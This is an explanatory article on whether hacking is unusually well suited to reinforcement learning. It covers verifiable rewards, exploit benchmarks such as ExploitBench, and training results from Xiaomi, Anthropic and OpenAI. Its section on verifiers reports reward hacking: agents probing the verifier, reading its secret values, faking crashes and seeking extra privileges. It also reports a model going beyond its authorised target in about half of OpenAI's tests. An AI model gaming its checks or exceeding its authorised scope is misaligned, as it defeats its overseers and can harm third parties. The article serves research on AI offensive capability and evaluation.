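# Is hacking an ideal task for reinforcement learning? The argument from verifiable feedback

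## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains AI models by trial and error. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use RL to improve their models at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Since 2025 several security and AI researchers have argued that hacking suits RL just as well, because an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails and a program can check which. If they are right, AI should get better at attacking computers faster than at most other work, including defending them. Others reply that the automatic check covers only part of what a real attacker has to do.

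### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. For example, a program might set aside room for a hundred characters of input but never check whether a user has sent more. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw to do something the system should forbid, such as reading another user's files. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2026) describes testing an exploit by running it and checking whether you can now do the forbidden thing. An intrusion is the whole operation against a live network: getting in, moving between machines, staying unnoticed and reaching a goal such as copying a customer database. It may need several exploits, or none if the attacker has a stolen password.

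RL takes place in an environment, a resettable software setting that contains a task, some tools and a verifier, the program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a practice machine and three succeed. The verifier gives those three a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actions in the three successful attempts more probable. The success rate climbs over many rounds and many machines. The method is attractive because nobody has to show the model how to do the task. But if all 100 attempts fail, they all get the same score, so the scores don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones and the model learns nothing. Researchers call a reward that is almost always zero a sparse reward. RL is also slow, which Hasegawa-Johnson's lecture *Reward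 Hacking* attributes to the amount of trial and error it requires, so the time and computing power needed for each attempt and each check matter a good deal.

### Verifier's law

The general principle behind the argument comes from Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei, an AI researcher known for work at OpenAI, starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check, whereas anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence and then need years to find out whether it works. Verifier's law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions:

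1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Fast checking: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Checking at scale: many checks can run at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to a single problem from worse to better.

Calling this a "law" overstates the evidence. Wei doesn't measure the claimed proportion, and the main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have set it. Nearly all popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions, and Wei adds that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. As a result, few well-known tests could have shown AI failing at an unverifiable task. The mechanism Wei proposes is more persuasive than this track record. Quick, clean checks let a developer take many training steps, each with a strong signal.

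Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, expressed a similar idea in a statement that Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. He said AI can practise a task if the environment is resettable (a new attempt can start afresh), efficient (many attempts are practical) and rewardable (an automatic process scores each one). Unlike Wei's conditions, which mostly concern the effort of checking an answer, Karpathy's also cover the effort of producing one.

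In a simple hacking task, the model starts with an ordinary user's account on a test machine and has to gain administrator rights. A file that only the administrator can read holds a long random string, new for each attempt. The model submits the string and the verifier compares it with the original.

The task has an objective truth, because the operating system defines who is an administrator. The check is fast, because comparing two strings takes a fraction of a second, although the attempt before it may take hours. It also scales, because the developer can copy the machine a thousand times and run a thousand attempts in parallel for the price of the computers. Noise is mostly low, because no model can guess the string, so a correct answer almost always means that the model reached the file. However, the model may have reached it through a mistake in the test set-up, and a correct string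 doesn't show whether the method would work again or set off an alarm.

The example fails on continuous reward. A model that finds the flaw, writes most of a working exploit and slips on the last step scores 0, the same as a model that types nonsense. Wei proposes averaging pass/fail results over many examples, so that 37 successes in 100 become a score of 0.37. This is a good way to compare two versions of a model, but it does not rank two failed attempts at the same machine, and if the target is so hard that all 100 attempts fail, the average is still 0. In *ExploitBench*, Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley (2026) reject the pass/fail view of exploitation and describe it as "a ladder of acquiring progressive capabilities", from running one faulty line of code to full control of the target. A developer can reward each rung if someone with the expertise writes a check for it. AI may also succeed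 without these intermediate rewards, since by Wei's own count most benchmarks lack a continuous reward and AI solved them anyway.

### The argument step by step

Written out in full, with the steps that its proponents tend to leave unsaid, the argument runs like this:

1. RL improves a model fastest at tasks where a program can score attempts correctly, quickly and in large numbers.
2. A program can score attempts at hacking in this way.
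3. Developers can build and reset vulnerable practice machines cheaply enough to allow a great many attempts.
4. Models already succeed at some of these tasks some of the time, so the reward is not always zero.
5. Skill gained on practice machines carries over to real targets.
6. Therefore RL will improve AI at real hacking unusually fast.

Most versions of the argument state premise 2 and rely on premise 1. Premise 4 is implicit in Wei's phrase "possible to solve". Premise 2 is much more likely to hold for exploits than for intrusions. Heelan considers exploit development an ideal case for automation, but is less sure about tasks where one wrong move on a live network ends the operation. The word "unusually" also requires a comparison with other fields. Hamidreza Saghir (2026), in *The verification asymmetry*, gives the most explicit RL version of the argument and groups offensive security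 with mathematics and programming as fields whose verifiers are fast, definitive and take few resources to run. By that reasoning, hacking is among the best tasks for RL, but not necessarily the best.

### Three versions and their authors

In *Winning the AI Cyber Race*, Sergej Epp (2025) applies Wei's law to security. He argues that offence has built-in verifiers, because an attacker can check success with yes-or-no questions: did they get a command prompt on the victim's machine, did the exploit work, did the data come out, does the system now report the user as administrator? On Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, he summarises the argument as "Offense has the cheapest verifier." Epp is chief information security officer of Sysdig, a cloud security company, and advises start-ups and venture funds, according to mnemonic's profile *Sergej Epp*. In August 2026, Sysdig launched an AI product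 for defending against AI-powered attacks (Sysdig, 2026), so the company gains when customers believe that such attacks are outrunning human defenders.

Thomas Ptacek published the most quoted version of the argument, *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, on a personal blog on 30 March 2026. Ptacek (2026) writes, "You can't design a better problem for an LLM agent than exploitation research," and gives as one reason that "exploit outcomes are straightforwardly testable success/failure trials". Ptacek has worked in software security since 1995 and co-founded the security firms Matasano and Latacora, according to Ptacek's own biography, *Thomas H. Ptacek*. Ptacek works for Fly.io, according to a 2026 podcast, *The Era of AI-Led Vulnerability Research With Tom Ptacek*. Fly.io rents out computers for AI agents and advertises them for uses that include running RL attempts in parallel (*Computers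 for agents, from sandboxes to production*). It would profit from more agents of any sort, so its interest in this particular claim is weaker than Sysdig's.

David Brumley, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and chief AI and science officer of the security company Bugcrowd, argues that cybersecurity fits RL because many stages of an exploit have an observable success condition. In *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, the talk that makes this case, Brumley (2026) reports supplying some partner companies with up to 10,000 RL environments a month. Bugcrowd (2026) put these environments on general sale in May 2026, so Brumley has a direct commercial interest in the argument. But Brumley also knows the argument's weaknesses well, and warns that a pass/fail score gives little information when most attempts on a target fail.

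### Training a model and searching with one

These authors often conflate two uses of a verifier. It can help train a model, which is the claim about RL. It can also help a finished model search, by letting it try something, check the result and try again without changing its weights. *The verifiability gradient*, a note by zby, distinguishes RL at training time from iteration at run time in its summary of Karpathy's view.

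RL training and repeated attempts can produce the same result, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a finished model breaks a certain program in 2% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in a hundred is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and the verifier picks out a successful one. If RL had raised the success rate per attempt to 20%, nine attempts would give the same probability. An observer who sees only the working exploit cannot tell whether it came from RL training or from more attempts.

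Ptacek's case is almost entirely about search. His main evidence is a procedure described to him by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. The user asks a finished model to look for a flaw, repeats the request starting from each source file in a project, then gives each report back to the model to check. Ptacek puts the success rate at almost 100%. Because the checker is a second run of the model, this is not a clean example of a quick mechanical test. Ptacek also traces much of the models' skill to what they learned from the world's source code and from documented types of flaw, which would make them good at this work without any RL on hacking. One colleague objected that much exploit technique has never been written down. RL would matter most for undocumented techniques, since a model cannot read about them but might discover one by chance in practice and be rewarded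 by a verifier.

The others mix the two uses as well. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that Wei calls a clever form of "guess-and-check", which is search. Epp cites an experiment in which splitting one agent into a coordinator and several executors, without any training, raised the result from 0 to 9 partial successes in 10 attacks on multi-machine networks. In an interview for Techzine's *AI gives attackers superpowers, so defenders must use it too*, Epp's point is that instant feedback makes AI effective at "training and running offensive agents", which covers both uses. Of the three, only Brumley is plainly talking about RL.

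Search by trial and error needs a verifier during the attack and a target, or a private copy of one, that tolerates failed attempts. A trained model can still apply what it learned in training when it has neither.

### The companion claim about defence

Epp also argues that AI will improve more slowly at defence than at offence, because most defensive work has no clear way to check whether it succeeded. The example is a company's alert system that processes a million events a day, of which 10 (1 in 100,000) are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average it raises 9.9 true alarms and 9,999.9 false ones a day, so its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 9.9 ÷ 10,009.8, or 0.099%. Epp gives 0.09%, having rounded the true alarms down to 9. An analyst would work through about a thousand alarms for each real attack, and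 a model trained on those alarms as if they were all correct would learn mostly from false alarms.

The calculation shows how rare attacks are. To raise precision to one half, the false-positive rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about 1 in 100,000. A trainer can still check a defender's answers in a practice network where the trainer planted the attacks, because the right label for every event is known.

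Saghir gives a better reason for the asymmetry. An attacker can prove that a vulnerability exists with one working exploit, but no finite number of tests can assure a defender that no attack has got through. When a defensive model reports "all clear", there is no way to tell at that moment whether the report is correct or the model has missed an attack. The answer may emerge months later or never, so there is no sound basis for rewarding the report during training.

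This applies much more to monitoring a network than to repairing software. A program can test whether a patch blocks a known exploit and leaves the application working, and Bugcrowd sells RL environments for patching and for auditing new code alongside the offensive ones. Epp's own figures do not fit the claim well here. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the share of flaws that autonomous systems found rose from 37% to 77% in a year, while the share they patched rose from 25% to 61%, a proportionally larger gain. In response to Ptacek's forecast, some readers of LWN's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) argued that developers can run the same search on their own code before they release it, while others replied that many small projects won't.

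Epp urges defenders to build the verifiers they lack. The proposals include fake credentials that no honest user would touch, so any use of them is a credible alarm; replays of known attacks to test whether detection rules fire; and written policies that a program can check, such as a ban on public access to a given data store. As evidence, Epp compares two AI systems. Microsoft's Project Ire, which backs its model with analysis tools and a validator, reached 98% precision in classifying Windows drivers, while Google's Sec-Gemini scored about 12% in reconstructing the timeline of an attack. Epp credits the verifiers for the difference, but the two systems did such different jobs that the comparison cannot isolate the verifiers' effect.

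Saghir considers a more ambitious fix, in which an attacking model and a defending model train against each other. The attacker's record of its own moves supplies the missing labels, which give the defender a usable reward. But the defender learns to catch only the attacks that the attacker can make.

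## How is a successful hack turned into a reward?

Sean Heelan's January 2026 experiment shows the automatic check in its simplest form. Heelan built agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, on two finished models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The agents had to write exploits for a previously unknown vulnerability in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code.

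In some scenarios the exploit had to open a command shell, a program that carries out the commands it receives. The verifier listened on a network port of the test machine, ran QuickJS with the exploit, and sent in a command to connect to that port. If the exploit had opened a shell, the shell carried out the command and the verifier received a connection. QuickJS cannot normally start other programs or make network connections, so without a shell no connection arrived. The verifier could therefore judge the exploit without anyone reading it.

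The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios, which differed in their goals and in the defences Heelan switched on. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four, mostly in under an hour. Runs were limited to 30 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents Heelan ran in parallel.

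Spending more tokens on search kept producing solutions to harder problems, but the experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show how much a model would learn if the same verifier supplied its rewards. QuickJS is also at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, and the exploits used known gaps in its defences.

### Why a crash makes a poor reward

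Heelan's agents started with a known flaw and a precise goal. When a model has to find the flaw itself, the usual evidence is an input that crashes the program. Brumley wants the verifier to run the program on such an input because models readily claim successes they haven't had. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) gives a related reason not to reward bare claims. It describes training a model to label code as vulnerable or safe, then testing it on pairs of flawed code and its repaired version. A model rewarded only for correct labels called both versions vulnerable in 31.7% of pairs. The figure was 19.0% when the reward also scored the type of flaw and the evidence cited.

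A model rewarded for causing crashes learns to cause crashes, which is different from learning to take control of a machine. Crashing a web server can take it offline, but controlling it lets an attacker read its data.

If every crash earns the same reward, the model may also learn to trigger the easiest bug repeatedly and never look for others. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, mentions dozens of reachable crashes in complex projects. For this reason, Xiaomi's verifier credits only a crash that matches the intended bug's type and location.

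A developer who wants the model to find one particular bug has to tell it which one, which reveals much of the answer. Some benchmarks supply a backtrace, the list of functions that were running when the program crashed. The model can then read one short function instead of searching the whole program. Brumley argues that even saying "there is a bug here" gives the model information that a real auditor wouldn't have.

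Real programs also contain bugs that the designer never noticed. Brumley reports that half of the hand-made challenges in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, an earlier contest for automated hacking systems, contained unknown vulnerabilities despite a design budget of about $60 million. A verifier with only one correct answer either gives no credit for finding such a bug or credits it as a different bug.

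Models succeed through unintended flaws often enough to distort results. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tests Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model not then on general release, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exploitation tasks. Mythos Preview achieved unauthorised code execution on 226 tasks, but 69 of those successes (31%) came through a flaw other than the intended vulnerability. The difference wouldn't matter to an attacker, but it would to a developer trying to teach a particular skill. ExploitGym needs a second AI model to tell whether a success used the intended vulnerability.

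### Scoring distinct bugs

Brumley's remedy is to ask the model for every vulnerability it can find, without saying whether there are any. The verifier runs each submitted input, discards those that do nothing, groups the rest by underlying bug and adds any new bug to its reference list. Recall is the share of that list the model found. *Reinforcement Learning Environments for Autonomous Cybersecurity Testing* (2026), ZenML's summary of the talk, defines precision as the number of verified vulnerabilities divided by the number of submissions.

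The written version of Brumley's talk includes an example with four submissions. The list of bugs starts with only A. Two submissions trigger A, one triggers an unlisted bug B, and one fails. The list then contains A and B, so recall is 2/2, or 100%. Precision is 75% if the verifier counts all three valid submissions, or 50% if it counts only the two distinct bugs. Brumley multiplies precision by recall but doesn't give a complete formula, so the score could be 0.75 or 0.5.

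Suppose the model submits A another hundred times. If duplicates count as valid, precision rises to 103/104, or 99%, and the reward once again favours repeating the easiest bug. If only distinct bugs count, precision falls to 2/104, or 2%. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) reports figures that fit the stricter count. Over three successive stretches of work, the Grok model submitted 18, 12 and 12 reports containing 18, 6 and 1 unique bugs, so its precision fell from 100% to 50% to 8%. A reward that ignored precision would have encouraged it to keep submitting after it had nearly stopped finding new bugs.

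Recall has a weakness too, because the list contains only known bugs. If a program has ten bugs and the list has two, a model that finds those two scores 100%. Errors in grouping can also distort the reward. Brumley's verifier groups crashes by comparing backtraces, much as Microsoft and Apple sort crash reports, but one bug can crash a program in several places. If a verifier counts that bug as two, it rewards the model twice.

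### Why rare successes teach so little

Many developers train models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). *Mastermind* (2026) explains that GRPO normalises rewards within a group of attempts. In the simplest version, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0 and 2 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 2/16 = 0.125. Each success then gets 1 − 0.125 = +0.875 and each failure gets 0 − 0.125 = −0.125, so training makes the successful actions more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every attempt gets 0, so the model learns nothing from a task that is too hard or too easy for it.

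Suppose the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts. The probability that a group of 16 contains no success is 0.999¹⁶, or 98.4%, so the developer needs about 63 groups, roughly 1,000 attempts, to get one the model can learn from. At $30 per attempt, the cost of one of Heelan's runs, those attempts would cost about $30,000. With a success rate of one in a hundred, 85% of groups still contain no success, but at one in ten only 19% do. Training therefore becomes much cheaper once a model succeeds fairly often, and the difficulty is getting it to that point.

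One solution is to start with easier tasks. Brumley ranks tasks by the difficulty of the target, from toy programs to hardened software, and of what the model must do with the flaw, from triggering it to taking full control. A developer can increase either difficulty as the model improves.

A developer can also give partial credit. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) does this in a task where the model must produce a particular sequence, giving more reward to attempts that are fewer edits away from the target. Counting edits won't work for exploits, because many different programs could exploit the same flaw and the developer may not have any of them to compare with. Partial credit for an exploit has to depend on what the unfinished exploit can already do.

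### A ladder with sixteen capabilities

ExploitBench provides checks of this kind. Lee and Brumley give an agent a known bug in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge, along with the patch that fixed it. V8 keeps JavaScript data in a walled-off region of memory called a sandbox, so an attacker who controls memory inside it still has to escape. The benchmark divides the path to full control into 16 capabilities in five tiers. Lee and Brumley tested nine models on 41 bugs. The table shows three of the models and the number of bugs on which each one reached each stage in at least one of three runs without hints.

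| Stage | What the verifier checks | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reach the faulty code | The input runs code that the patch changed | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the bug | The input shows a fault in the vulnerable version | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gain some control of memory inside the sandbox | The exploit passes random challenges there | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Gain some access to memory outside it | The exploit passes random challenges there | 21 | 2 | 0 |
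| Run the attacker's own code | The code sets a random label that JavaScript alone cannot set | 18 | 0 | 0 |

For the exploit capabilities, the verifier repeats its test in three rounds with new random values and gives credit only if the exploit passes all three. This takes a few seconds at most, whereas in the runs where Mythos Preview gained access outside the sandbox, it took about two hours on average to first do so.

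In an invented example, sixteen attempts all fail to take full control, but twelve achieve five capabilities and four achieve nine. A pass/fail reward gives every attempt 0. If the ladder gives one point per capability, the average is 6, so the four better attempts get +3 relative to the average and the other twelve get −1, and the model can learn from the difference.

Lee and Brumley tested finished models and did not train any on the ladder, so they did not measure how much it speeds up learning. *Mastermind* does use graded milestones as a training reward, but on a different collection of vulnerabilities. The ladder also leaves large gaps between some stages. Without hints, seven of the eight publicly available models never escaped the sandbox, so for them the reward for escaping it would have been as sparse as a pass/fail score. The highest check relies on a peculiarity of V8, so it won't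 carry over to other programs.

Hints during a run can also raise scores, but Lee and Brumley advise against training with them because the model may come to depend on them. Their effects were also inconsistent. With prompts to submit work or keep going, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 bugs, up from 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 8, down from 16.

Accounts of GPT-5.5's score conflict. In the ExploitBench paper, it ran its own code on none of the 41 bugs, or on one when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In an article for Bugcrowd a few days later, Brumley gave the figure as two, which The Decoder also reported from the public leaderboard. But in the talk, Brumley put GPT-5.5 at 68%, which would be 28 bugs, and Mythos Preview at 30 bugs instead of 18. Different budgets or tools might explain the differences, but no published comparison shows that they do.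 The paper describes its runs and limits in full, so its figures are the most reliable for May 2026.

Newer models have since overtaken all of these results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an ExploitBench score of 100% for the model of that name, released in September 2026, and 78.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Epoch AI, percentages on the public leaderboard are the average share of the 16 capabilities reached, so 78.5% on that scale would not mean full control on 78.5% of the bugs.

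OpenAI was concerned that the models had seen material about these old bugs in training, so it built a second test from 20 V8 bugs from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0%, and Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits. The fall from 100% to 39% doesn't measure memorisation alone, because the newer test also differs in other ways: it tests for full code execution, includes complete Chrome releases and may contain bugs that don't permit full code execution. OpenAI reports that Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during this test, so a test built around specified bugs can turn up others.

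### When the verifier becomes the target

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes reward hacking as the use of unintended shortcuts that a reward leaves open. It can happen in any field, but getting better at hacking, unlike getting better at algebra, also makes a model better at tampering with the program that checks its answers. This verifier is software too, and the training rewards skill at finding and using flaws in software, so a verifier that is secure against the model at the start of training may not be secure at the end.

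Training can also make a rare cheat common. Suppose a model finds a real exploit in one attempt in 1,000 and a hole in the test set-up in one in 50. About 20 of every 21 rewarded attempts are then cheats, so the algorithm mostly reinforces cheating.

Early prototypes of ExploitBench had two such holes, which let agents read the verifier's secret values or fake a crash. Lee and Brumley closed both. Their audit of 615 later runs found 19 cases of agents probing the verifier or seeking extra privileges, and two attempts to write to forbidden parts of the system. It also found 429 submissions that relied on fixed memory addresses, which stop working when the verifier changes the memory layout. None of these attempts earned credit. Some of the 429 may have been clumsy exploits rather than cheats. The audit was also automated, so it could find only the kinds of cheating its designers thought to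 look for.

Brumley's policy of rewarding unexpected bugs makes verification harder, because the verifier has to reward an unforeseen bug in the target but not one in the test system, though finding either may take the same skill. Bugcrowd says that building verifiers that resist reward hacking is one of the hard parts of creating RL environments, and that collecting vulnerable programs is not.

A model may also go beyond the target it is authorised to hack. OpenAI tested for this by giving models difficult or impossible hacking tasks. With production safeguards off, Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI based the test on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that incident, OpenAI placed strict controls on training and evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not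 show that the model will behave reliably in other settings.

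## What has training on hacking tasks achieved?

Xiaomi's paper *MiMo-V2.6* describes in detail a commercial training run that included hacking. The model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, practised one hacking skill, which was writing an input that triggers a known bug in a given software project. This is a common first step towards an exploit. *MiMo-V2.6* also gives the supply of examples as a practical reason for choosing this task. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by feeding them random inputs, offers tens of thousands of bugs that people have confirmed by hand, more than any other security task has.

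Each of these bugs comes with a report from a sanitizer, a tool that monitors a program's memory and records what kind of error occurred and in which function. Xiaomi's verifier checks whether the model's crash matches the error type and location in this report. Comparing short pieces of text takes almost no computing power and always gives the same result for the same crash. Xiaomi also writes the task description from this report, so the description specifies exactly which crash will earn the reward.

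Xiaomi rejected two other ways of checking. The first is used by CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities, which accepts an input if it crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the patched one. If the patch was incomplete, a correct input crashes both versions and fails the check. Unrelated changes between the two versions can also alter the result. In training, such errors would discourage correct solutions or reinforce wrong ones. The second was to use AI judges, which gave different verdicts on the same input from one run to the next.

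Matching the error type and location can also give the wrong result, for example when two bugs cause the same type of error in one function. But the main limitation is that the model never has to find an unknown bug and gets no extra reward for turning a crash into control of the program.

### Large gains, with several possible causes

The table compares Xiaomi's previous large model with the two new ones, Flash (310 billion weights) and Pro (1.02 trillion).

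| Test | Task | V2.5-Pro | V2.6-Flash | V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known bug | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| SEC Bench Pro | Trigger a complex bug from a bug report | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 |
| ExploitBench | Turn a browser-engine bug into control | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 |
| ExploitGym | Use a bug to run unauthorised code | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 |
| DeepSWE | Complete long programming tasks | 19.0 | 67.9 | 71.9 |
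| AutomationBench | Carry out office work across applications | 16.0 | 52.3 | 53.1 |

The models score highest on the skill they practised and much lower on exploit development. Part of the gap on ExploitGym comes from the test itself, because many of its bugs may not allow an attacker to run code. Its designers estimate that 60–70% do, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The 17.8% score is still far below that range.

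Flash and Pro score almost the same on CyberGym, which closely resembles their training, but Pro is well ahead on the other hacking tests. It scores 1.4 times as high on SEC Bench Pro, almost twice as high on ExploitBench and three times as high on ExploitGym. Training therefore did not close the gap between the models on more complex bugs or exploitation, as it did on CyberGym. Pro is the larger model, and its lead probably comes from other abilities, such as better programming or more knowledge of how software works.

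Hacking made up only 4% of the RL tasks, while coding made up 68%. Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, so a step with that mix would include about 63 hacking tasks and 1,000 hacking attempts. Programming and office-work scores also rose steeply in the same run, so general improvement could explain much of the rise in hacking scores.

RL was also only one stage of the training. Xiaomi first trained the model on records of agents at work, and after RL trained it to reproduce the behaviour of specialised teacher models. On the programming benchmark DeepSWE, nearly three quarters of the improvement over V2.5-Pro came before RL began. V2.5-Pro scored 19.0, while V2.6-Pro scored 58.4 at the start of RL and 72.6 at the end of it.

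Xiaomi corrected faulty CyberGym test environments using the method behind its own training verifier. This probably made the test more accurate, but also more like the training. Xiaomi's score of 94.0 is therefore not directly comparable with other developers' results on the original version.

### Experiments that isolate RL

Xiaomi ran a cleaner experiment on a model with 9 billion weights. It first trained the model to imitate MiMo's work in several fields, then trained it with RL on about 1,000 bug-triggering tasks. On an in-house test of the same kind of task, the model scored 5.7 at the start, 31.3 after imitation and 47.0 after RL. RL on hacking tasks accounts for the last 15.7 points, because nothing else changed in that step. Imitation added 25.6 points, more than RL did.

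*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a task with several steps. A model with 4 billion weights had to gain administrator rights on a Linux machine and prove it by reading a file that only the administrator can open.

For training, a program generated practice machines with ten types of weakness, varying details such as usernames, passwords and file locations. The researchers excluded the final test's values from these machines, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising them.

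The model first imitated 2,000 successful attempts by a larger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Surprisingly, the best examples came from the larger model when it had not seen the solution. Models trained on its full reasoning in that case solved 73.2% of a separate set of practice machines, compared with 65.2% when it had seen the solution. Without the solution, the larger model has to explore and recover from dead ends, as the smaller model must.

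Each attempt then earned +1 for success or −1 for failure during RL. A success could earn up to 0.1 more for using less time, and an invalid command format subtracted 0.05. These adjustments were small enough that every success scored higher than every failure.

The final test had 12 scenarios with ten attempts at each. Each attempt was limited to 20 rounds, where a round is one response from the model and the commands it issues. The original model succeeded in 49 of 120 attempts (40.8%), the imitation-trained model in 95 (79.2%) and the RL-trained model in 112 (93.3%). RL added 14 percentage points, which removed 17 of the 25 failures left after imitation training. The two stages of training cost an estimated $121. Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every attempt, but with a limit of five rounds it succeeded in 66.7%, compared with 78.3% for the small model.

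The results on unseen cases are mixed. The model succeeded in all 100 attempts at ten scenarios that used types of weakness from the training with new details. Another scenario had no direct equivalent in training, but the model could already solve it before training. The last type, which the researchers deliberately left out of training, required escaping from Docker, software that isolates programs from the rest of a machine. The model succeeded in only two of ten attempts, while Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without this training, succeeded in all ten. The small model seems to have learned to apply known methods reliably without learning a new one.

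More RL made the problem worse. With all four reward designs, success on unseen practice machines peaked and then fell, while success on the training machines stayed high. The drop was largest with a bonus for using fewer rounds, from a peak of 90% to 75% by the end of training. Models trained with that bonus often tried familiar exploits before looking for any sign that they would work.

Normann and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had applied this kind of RL to an interactive security task. Their study supports the claim that a simple pass/fail reward can work if the model already succeeds some of the time. It provides much less evidence about unfamiliar targets. Every test machine had a way in, so the study did not test whether the model can recognise a secure one.

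### Where did Mythos Preview's skill come from?

The companies with the strongest models disclose less about their training on hacking. The trade in environments that Brumley describes is evidence that developers want such training, but not of how much it improves their models.

One figure for the scale of training appears to be a misunderstanding. Doyhenard (2026) wrote in *Learning to Cheat* that OpenAI had run more than 7 billion agent attempts in a few weeks just for hacking capabilities. The source was a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at the Black Hat security conference. But Chaos Labs (2026), in an account of the same talk, gives 7 billion as the number of logs that OpenAI reviewed to reconstruct the Hugging Face breach.

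The main dispute concerns Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, turned known bugs in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, which they attribute to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

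Some outsiders without inside information suspect from the model's results that Anthropic did use RL on hacking tasks. They point out that the model improved enormously at hacking, substantially at software engineering and less in most other fields, and that a sudden jump in one skill usually follows targeted practice. Anthropic also had hacking tests for safety checks that it could have turned into training environments.

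Anthropic's public documents don't settle the matter. In its passage on training, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) mentions "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" but does not list the tasks. The word "explicitly" also doesn't rule out indirect training. A model might learn much of what it needs to exploit memory errors by practising finding and repairing them in ordinary programming work.

Comparing the jump in hacking with the jump in general ability gives some indirect evidence of how much targeted training contributed. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On general ability, *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months, which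 would put it at least four months ahead. The two leads are close enough that general improvement could account for most of the jump in hacking, but the interval is so wide that the effect of a modest amount of targeted training could easily be hidden within it.

Xiaomi's results also make Anthropic's explanation more plausible. In RL, V2.6-Pro practised triggering bugs but not writing full exploits, yet it scored 17.8% on ExploitGym. Cheng and colleagues reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview exploited the intended bug in 157 of the same 898 tasks, or 17.5%. A model can evidently become much better at writing exploits without RL on that exact task.

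If Anthropic is right, Mythos Preview is not an example of RL on hacking, and its success is not direct evidence for the argument. It might still support a looser version, in which practice on programming tasks with automatic tests also improves hacking. If so, direct training could add further gains that Anthropic has not yet made, and a company couldn't prevent a strong programming model from learning to hack just by leaving hacking tasks out of its training.

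If the outsiders are right, the jump from 2 to 181 Firefox exploits would be the most impressive result of RL on hacking so far. Other developers might then be able to reproduce it by building enough environments, even with a weaker starting model.

### Has hacking improved faster than other skills?

If hacking is an ideal task for RL, models should improve at it faster than at most other tasks under similar training. Most available growth figures don't test this. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes hacking performance as already improving rapidly before that model, but rapid improvement was common across AI. Epoch AI's seven-month lead compares hacking performance with earlier hacking performance, not with programming.

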